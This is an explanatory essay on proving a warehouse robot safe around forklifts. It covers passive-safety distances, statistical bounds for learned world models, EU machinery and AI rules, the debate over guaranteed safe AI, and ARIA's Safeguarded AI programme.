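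The opposing argument is that a conventional scanner misses hazards that a learned model could predict. At the crossing, a model that had learned the usual traffic could slow the robot before the forklift came into view. A camera network might also detect forks that the scanner misses, or a load that is starting to tip.

The article gives the example of a robot that punctured a can of bear repellent at a New Jersey fulfilment centre in 2018. More than 50 workers needed treatment on site, and 24 went to hospital. The robot had worked as designed, but its safety system did not account for what the robot was carrying. The article concludes that the site needed a better risk assessment. That seems right, but the accident also shows that an independent safety system can miss a hazard its designers did not consider.

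Engineers can get some of both benefits by letting the learned model make the robot more cautious but never less. If the model slows the robot from 2 to 1 m/s before the corner, the robot needs only 0.5 m to stop instead of 1.5 m. The scanner still works as before if the model fails to predict a forklift. A false prediction delays the robot, and if it brakes hard unnecessarily, a forklift could hit it from behind. The manufacturer could not count the model towards the performance level, but the robot would probably be safer.

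### A 5% bound and an hourly failure rate

Statistical guarantees for learned world models are still very far from these failure rates. Suppose a robot makes a new plan every two seconds, and a theorem guarantees that the probability of it leaving its tube (the reachable sets around the planned path) is at most 5% for each plan. The robot makes 1,800 plans an hour, so the 5% limits add up to 90. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, this sum places no useful limit on the probability that the robot leaves its tube during the hour.

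To prove a rate of at most one failure in a million hours, the probability per plan would have to be at most

$$\delta = \frac{10^{-6}}{1800} \approx 5.6 \times 10^{-10}.$$

For plans of $T = 20$ steps, the minimum number of calibration samples, $T/\delta - 1$, is then about 36 billion.

A million robots that each contributed one sample every two seconds could collect 36 billion samples in 20 hours. But the samples would have to be exchangeable with the errors at the site where the robot works, which is unlikely when they come from hundreds of buildings. Because 36 billion samples would be barely enough, the error bound would also be the largest error among them. One faulty image could make the bound so large that the robot would never be allowed to move.

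The two figures are comparable only in order of magnitude, because a robot can leave the tube without colliding and a performance level rates a safety function rather than the probability of an accident. Still, the theorem allows an average of up to 90 departures from the tube per hour. Even if only one in a million led to a collision, that would allow one collision in about 11,000 hours. A robot that plans with such a bound therefore still needs an independent safety function.

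### European rules for learned safety components

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive. Some of its general requirements match the assumptions in the proofs. Errors in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations, so a verified program such as VeriPhy's would be useful evidence. The brakes must be safe on every kind of floor the manufacturer allows for, so a braking rate measured on a dry floor is not enough if the manufacturer also allows oily floors.

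In the European Union, machines that keep learning also must not act outside their defined task and movement space or change their own settings in ways that could create a hazard. A robot that updated its world model every night could probably comply if the updates affected only the planner. If they also changed the safety filter, the manufacturer would have to show that no update could make it less safe.

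Software-based safety systems in such machines must also record data on their safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. Only national authorities checking compliance can demand these records, so the records are unlikely to fill the gap in public data on robots and forklifts.

Learned safety components need an independent assessment if they have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Ordinary devices for detecting people are on a different list, and their manufacturers can do the assessment themselves if they follow a harmonised standard, which EU law recognizes as a way to meet its requirements. *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), from Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy, explains the difference.

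The meaning of "self-evolving" is less clear. Intertek (2025), a testing company, points out that most machine learning models have fixed parameters once in use. A narrow reading would exclude these models, but *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* says that even a model trained in advance may count if it behaves adaptively during operation. This is the company's interpretation, and a manufacturer that uses a fixed network to detect people can't yet be sure which procedure applies.

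A learned planner behind a certified scanner probably doesn't need this assessment, because the scanner performs the safety function. But if engineers use the planner's predictions to shorten the safety distance, the model becomes part of the safety function.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would have added a second set of requirements for such a model. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, avoids most of this overlap. The European Commission must add the relevant AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through further legislation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

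These requirements will cover only high-risk systems. An AI system in a machine is high-risk if it meets two conditions:

- It is a safety component, meaning that its purpose is to reduce risks to people or property, or that its failure would endanger them.
- The machinery rules require an independent assessment of the product. This includes products whose manufacturers can avoid that assessment by following harmonised standards.

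Systems that only improve efficiency, automation or convenience are not safety components in this sense. According to the Department for the Economy, the UK government believes relatively few machines currently meet both conditions.

The new rules will require manufacturers to monitor products after sale and report serious incidents. This could provide some of the missing accident data, but mainly for robots with learned safety components. If a forklift driver swerved around a robot with a conventional scanner and hit a rack, the manufacturer would probably not have to report it under these rules.

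Technical guidance on AI in machinery is still at an early stage. IBF Solutions, a machinery safety company, names two documents: ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, on functional safety and AI systems, and ISO/TR 22100-5:2021, on machine learning in the risk assessment of machines. Both are technical reports, which give guidance but set no requirements, so a manufacturer cannot certify a robot against them. According to EUROGIP, no harmonised standards on AI are available yet under the Machinery Regulation.

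### Assurance cases and causal world models

Where no standard covers a system fully, engineers can write an assurance case, a structured argument that connects a safety claim to evidence. This is a natural place for a conditional guarantee, because each of its assumptions becomes a claim that needs its own evidence. For the robot in the aisle, the case might look like this:

| Claim | Possible evidence |
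|---|---|
| The moving robot never touches a forklift if the assumptions hold | the passive safety proof |
| The robot's program follows the proved rule | a chain of verified tools like VeriPhy |
| No forklift exceeds 2.2 m/s | tests of the speed limiters and months of speed measurements |
| The robot brakes at 1 m/s² or more | regular brake tests with a full load on the worst permitted floor |
| The robot detects every part of a forklift at 4.98 m | tests with forks at different heights and in different light |

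The claim about detection is probably the hardest to support.

A learned world model could also contribute evidence, but Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, argues that accurate predictions are not enough. Zou distinguishes between predicting what is likely to happen and working out what would happen if conditions changed. A model may learn that collisions are more common when visibility is poor, but an assurance case needs to show how worsening visibility changes the risk, which requires a model that represents causes.

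Suppose a warehouse dims its lights at night, when few forklifts are driving. In the recordings, robots meet a forklift in 2% of bright crossings and 0.1% of dim ones. A model trained without the time of day correctly learns that dim aisles are almost empty. If the lights fail at noon, the model will predict a 0.1% chance of a forklift, but the real chance is still 2%, and the cameras capture less detail. A causal model would represent that night causes both the dim lighting and the reduced traffic, and that dimming the lights doesn't itself reduce traffic.

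Zou proposes Structural Causal World Models to support this kind of reasoning, from the first requirements to daily operation. Zou makes a convincing case that the problem is real, but causes are difficult to learn from ordinary recordings. If the lights and the traffic always change together, engineers cannot tell from the data which of them matters. They need either prior knowledge or an experiment, such as switching off the lights at noon.

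Engineers can already answer some of these questions with the hand-written model behind passive safety. If oil halves the braking rate, they can put the new value into the formula. To do the same with a learned model, they would need a latent number that stands for the braking rate, and evidence that changing it has the same effect in the model as oil on the floor has on the real robot.

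## Is a guarantee about a model worth having when the world differs from it?

In an assurance case for the robot in the aisle, the passive safety proof supports one claim, and each of the proof's assumptions needs separate evidence. Researchers disagree about whether a proof with so many conditions is worth having. Their dispute is about the general scheme that Dalrymple and colleagues call "guaranteed safe AI", which combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

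Andrew Dickson criticises the scheme in the essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used program for testing software, also criticises it in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, answers both in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argues only that the approach deserves serious investment, though it may fail and will not solve every problem. She was helping to run a British research programme built on the scheme, so she had a stake in the answer.

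Much of the argument concerns harder cases than a warehouse, such as dangerous viruses and chatbots. The robot and the forklift are a favourable test for the scheme because the physics is simple and site managers can control who drives.

### Sound but not exact

Dickson's basic objection is that any proof will be about "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. Ammann agrees that no model is perfect but replies that a model can be sound without being exact. A sound model never rules out anything that can really happen. For example, a model that claims only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the temperature. Such a model is called an over-approximation because it allows for more than the world will actually do.

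Suppose a model predicts that the forklift will approach at exactly 2.0 m/s. That prediction is false if the driver goes at 2.1 m/s. The passive safety proof assumes only that the forklift moves at up to 2.2 m/s in any direction, so it covers swerving, reversing and distracted driving without modeling any of them. Ammann's reply succeeds against this version of Dickson's objection because the proof is no weaker for using an extremely crude model of the driver.

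The speed bound works even in a case where Ammann expects difficulty. She concedes that the approach is less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do, unless something like the law of large numbers evens out their actions. Suppose drivers slow down at a corner 95% of the time, independently of each other. In 10,000 crossings, the number who slow down will typically be within about 22 of 9,500, so the site can predict its delays very well. It can't predict what the next driver will do, but the passive safety proof doesn't need it to.

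Ammann's example of a good simple model is the simulation, fitted to data, in which Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot was entirely trained. The hardest part to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat, but a learned approximation with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. Ammann admits that this approximation has no certified error bound. She suggests that a runtime monitor could detect when the real data depart from it and switch to a backup controller.

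The example therefore supports the claim that simple models can be useful, but not that they can be sound. Suppose engineers measure 100 emergency stops on the warehouse floor and find an average braking rate of 1.0 m/s², with individual stops between 0.8 and 1.2. A table-tennis robot could plan with an average like this and lose a few points. The robot in the aisle would need 1.41 m to stop instead of 1.125 m if it braked at only 0.8 m/s². A sound model has to use 0.8 m/s² or less, which lengthens the passive safety distance from 4.98 m to at least 6.14 m. The engineers would also need a reason beyond the 100 tests to believe that no stop will ever be weaker than the model assumes.

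### The cost of a bound that is wide enough

In a comment on Ammann's essay, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that anyone can find sound over-approximations that are also informative. That goes too far for the forklift, since the assumption that it obeys a speed limit is informative and can be true, although it is false whenever a driver speeds. Engineers can widen the model to allow for speeding and other failures, and the table shows the effect of doing so one step at a time.

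| What the model allows for | Distance needed at 1.5 m/s | Permitted speed 1 m from a forklift |
|---|---|---|
| Forklifts at up to 2.2 m/s | 4.98 m | 0.27 m/s |
| Forklifts at up to 4.0 m/s | 7.95 m | 0.09 m/s |
| Also brakes at half strength | 15.4 m | 0.02 m/s |
| Also forks that reach 0.9 m beyond the detected body | 16.3 m | none |
| Also position errors of 30 cm | 16.6 m | none |

Each allowance in the table is reasonable by itself, but together they stop the traffic, because the robot must not set off while a forklift is within about 2 m, even a parked one. The effects of the first two allowances also compound. Weak brakes double the robot's stopping time, and the model must assume that the forklift drives at the higher speed for all of that time.

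Engineers can solve this by changing the warehouse instead of the model. Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the scheme, argues in the discussion below Ammann's essay that engineers do not have to model the world as they find it, because they can design systems for which simple models are good enough. Chip designers do this when they follow rules that keep a chip's behaviour predictable. In the warehouse, working speed limiters would bring the 4.0 m/s back down to 2.2, and regular brake tests would support the original braking rate, so the model's soundness would depend on maintenance as well as mathematics.

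No bound, however wide, covers an object the model leaves out. Ammann quotes the computer scientist Tom Dietterich's objection that nobody can prove safety in an open world because that would require a perfect measure of one's own ignorance. She replies that a specification only has to state which conditions the system may enter, and that AI tools could look for gaps by generating counterexamples.

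This reply is weaker. The model of the aisle contains positions on the floor, speeds and directions, but no heights, so a carton falling from a shelf doesn't appear in it until it lands. Raising the forklift's top speed in the model would not add the falling carton. An AI tool might well suggest adding it, since falling cartons are an obvious hazard around shelves. But Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to include all future effects that matter for the specification, and no tool can show that its list of suggestions is complete.

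### How much the robot has to measure

Dickson also argues that a proof about the real world needs detailed and complete data about the starting conditions. Ammann replies that this is true only of models that predict a single future. For a model that allows for many futures, it is often enough to prove that some quantity stays below a limit.

For a robot in a warehouse aisle, the passive safety rule requires the robot's own speed and the distance to the nearest obstacle, and a larger safety margin covers small errors in both. The rule does not require a nearby forklift's current speed, heading or load, or where its driver is looking.

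However, the robot needs a complete list of the obstacles that could reach it before it stops, because no margin compensates for a forklift missing from that list. Dickson's objection therefore holds for completeness but not for precision. Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this in a footnote, where they accept that even with perfect knowledge of the physics, facts about the starting conditions have to come from data and observation.

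### Short guarantees that can be renewed

Dickson expects even a successful proof to cover only short periods. Ammann accepts that this may be true but does not think it matters much. Her example is black-box Simplex, which only has to check far enough ahead to confirm that the fallback controller can still take over.

In the aisle, the robot runs a check ten times a second. Each check covers the next 0.1 seconds and any braking that follows, 1.65 seconds in all. If every check passes or triggers the brakes, and the assumptions hold, the robot is passively safe for the whole shift. Repeating a guarantee that covers less than two seconds is therefore enough, which is a strong answer to Dickson.

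Renewing the guarantee does not make its assumptions any more likely to hold, and the chance that one fails grows with the number of checks. An eight-hour shift contains 288,000 checks. If an assumption failed in one check out of a million, independently each time, the chance of at least one failure during the shift would be 25%.

The argument also needs a safe state to return to, which the robot has because passive safety counts a stationary robot as safe. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nobody can simply switch off the controller of a moving car, so a backup system must first bring the car to a safe state. They propose a smaller specification for this backup, with weaker assumptions about the surroundings. A warehouse robot could similarly have a guarantee of passive safety while all forklifts keep to the limit. After it detects a violation, the guarantee would cover only braking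 at once and staying put.

### Has the problem only moved?

In his talk, Hatfield-Dodds argues more generally that a proof relative to a model shifts the problem to showing that the model matches the world closely enough. He would rather people spent their time on threat modelling, that is, asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

Ammann answers that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least makes them explicit so that others can check them. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point and cite the history of bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better theory later helped cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade, although that theory was surely approximate too.

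A proof that shifts the safety problem onto its assumptions is worthwhile if those assumptions are easier to check. With the proof, a site has to show that no truck exceeds 2.2 m/s, which a limiter can enforce and a sensor can measure, rather than consider everything a driver might do near a robot. The formula also shows how much each threat matters. A forklift moving 1 m/s faster adds 1.65 m to the passive safety distance, an extra 0.1 seconds of reaction time adds 0.57 m, and 10% weaker brakes add 0.51 m. Threat modelling alone would probably list all three without showing that speed deserves the most attention.

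The proof does not produce the list of threats, though. Reading the formula would not lead anyone to think of a collapsing rack or of forks coming down on a worker, both of which a good threat model might include. A site needs both a proof and a threat model. Hatfield-Dodds might not object, since he says he likes formal verification, wants a mix of approaches, and mainly opposes exaggerated claims.

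He also argues that AI models have far too many weights to reason about, and that a proof is irrelevant if it treats a computer's rounded numbers as exact. Ammann largely agrees about the weights but replies that the guarantees concern the formal world model, not a large AI model. Rounding is manageable in a small safety filter, as the verified robot program built with VeriPhy shows.

### Can monitors catch the rest?

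Ammann relies on a runtime monitor to detect when the world departs from the model, and on a more cautious controller to take over when it does. Hatfield-Dodds agrees that monitors are an excellent idea but says they would be pointless if people believed they had a guarantee.

That criticism is unfair to a conditional guarantee, which needs a monitor to check its conditions. But the word "guaranteed" can easily lead to this misunderstanding, and another commenter on Ammann's essay calls it a misnomer for something that is only one of several layers of protection.

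The more serious problem is that a monitor may detect a deviation too late. Whether it detects the speeding forklift in time depends on how far away the robot first sees it. Weak brakes are harder to detect in time, because a robot driving at a steady speed gets no information about its brakes. If there is oil on the floor, the first sign may come during an emergency stop, when the fallback controller is already braking as hard as it can. The robot could brake briefly from time to time to test its grip. At its assumed braking rate, it would slow from 1.5 to 1.4 m/s in a tenth of a second, whereas with half the grip it would slow only to 1.45 m/s. This test would detect worn brakes early, but not a patch of oil farther down the aisle.

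### The machine in the proof and the machine on the floor

Dickson compares the scheme with the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers had verified that the program contained no design errors, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed or that a transistor would not fail. He also asks how anyone can know that the machine in front of them is the one described in the proof.

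Ammann proposes to attach proofs to systems with cryptographic authentication, a kind of digital signature that reveals any change, and adds that the hardware must be protected against tampering. A warehouse could use this to confirm that the code in a robot's safety filter is the code that someone verified, and not a later update. But a signature can't reveal that the brake pads have worn down or that the scanner points at the ceiling because someone has bent its bracket. The site still needs inspections for those parts, as Dickson expects.

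He also doubts that AI will help in time, because he expects it to speed up proofs more than modelling and specification. Ammann expects AI assistants to help with modelling too, by drafting parts of a model and finding mistakes in it for human experts to check. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), a letter inviting teams to apply for funding, she describes getting the specification and assumptions right for a real system as still "genuinely hard". This is true of the robot in the aisle. A computer checked the passive safety proof in under five minutes, but measuring how reliably a scanner detects forks in every kind of light could take months.

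### What ARIA did with its Safeguarded AI programme

Hatfield-Dodds called the scheme "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this was unfair because the proposal was less than a year old, and pointed to upcoming tests in projects funded by ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme has since changed direction.

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out the original plan, in which AI would help experts build a "gatekeeper", a system that lets an autonomous AI act only within verified limits. The programme had three parts: tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning to produce AI systems that could pass the checks, and applications. By its end, the programme was to demonstrate better performance and robustness than existing operations in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity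 grid or managing a supply chain. Dalrymple hoped that success would persuade governments and companies to use the most powerful AI only inside such systems. Nine teams received funding in the applications part, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

In November 2025, ARIA dropped the machine-learning part. Dalrymple explains in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the leading AI models had improved faster than he expected. He thought they would soon have many of the required abilities anyway, so a dedicated team would add much less. ARIA moved the £18 million reserved for the machine-learning work to the tools.

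ARIA then also cancelled a planned second round of funding for applications in cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical processes. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, again gives the pace of AI as the reason. The original plan had allowed for the possibility that high-risk AI would not become openly available, which ARIA now considers refuted. ARIA wanted to concentrate on cybersecurity, where it saw the most urgent need. Projects from the first round continue to their planned end. One of them builds mathematical models of pharmaceutical supply chains, based on interviews with more than 80 people who work in them.

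Ammann, who has taken over as programme director, published a new thesis in May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*. She writes that the programme now aims to make society more resilient because AI is progressing quickly and timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. It starts with cybersecurity because the need is urgent and an earlier American programme showed that verified software can withstand determined attacks, including on a helicopter with people on board. ARIA has funded eight cybersecurity projects so far, and its *Funding opportunities* lists a £20 million call for more work of this kind.

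None of these reasons is about robots, and ARIA did not conclude that guarantees for physical machines are impossible. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, its theory teams are still looking for ways to "soundly over approximate" many kinds of system. But the cancelled round could have provided the sort of demonstration Hatfield-Dodds asked for, one that faced all the difficulties of the physical world. Success in cybersecurity would be weaker evidence for the warehouse, because a proof about a forklift depends on measurements of the forklift, while a proof about a program concerns the same code that the computer runs, apart from hardware faults.

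In the programme's thesis, Ammann plans to return to physical systems as the tools improve. The thesis describes a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller that engineers certify as a whole, which is essentially the design of the robot in the aisle. It also lists "robotics in human environments" as a possible application. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and Ammann leaves open whether there will be another call for applications that year.
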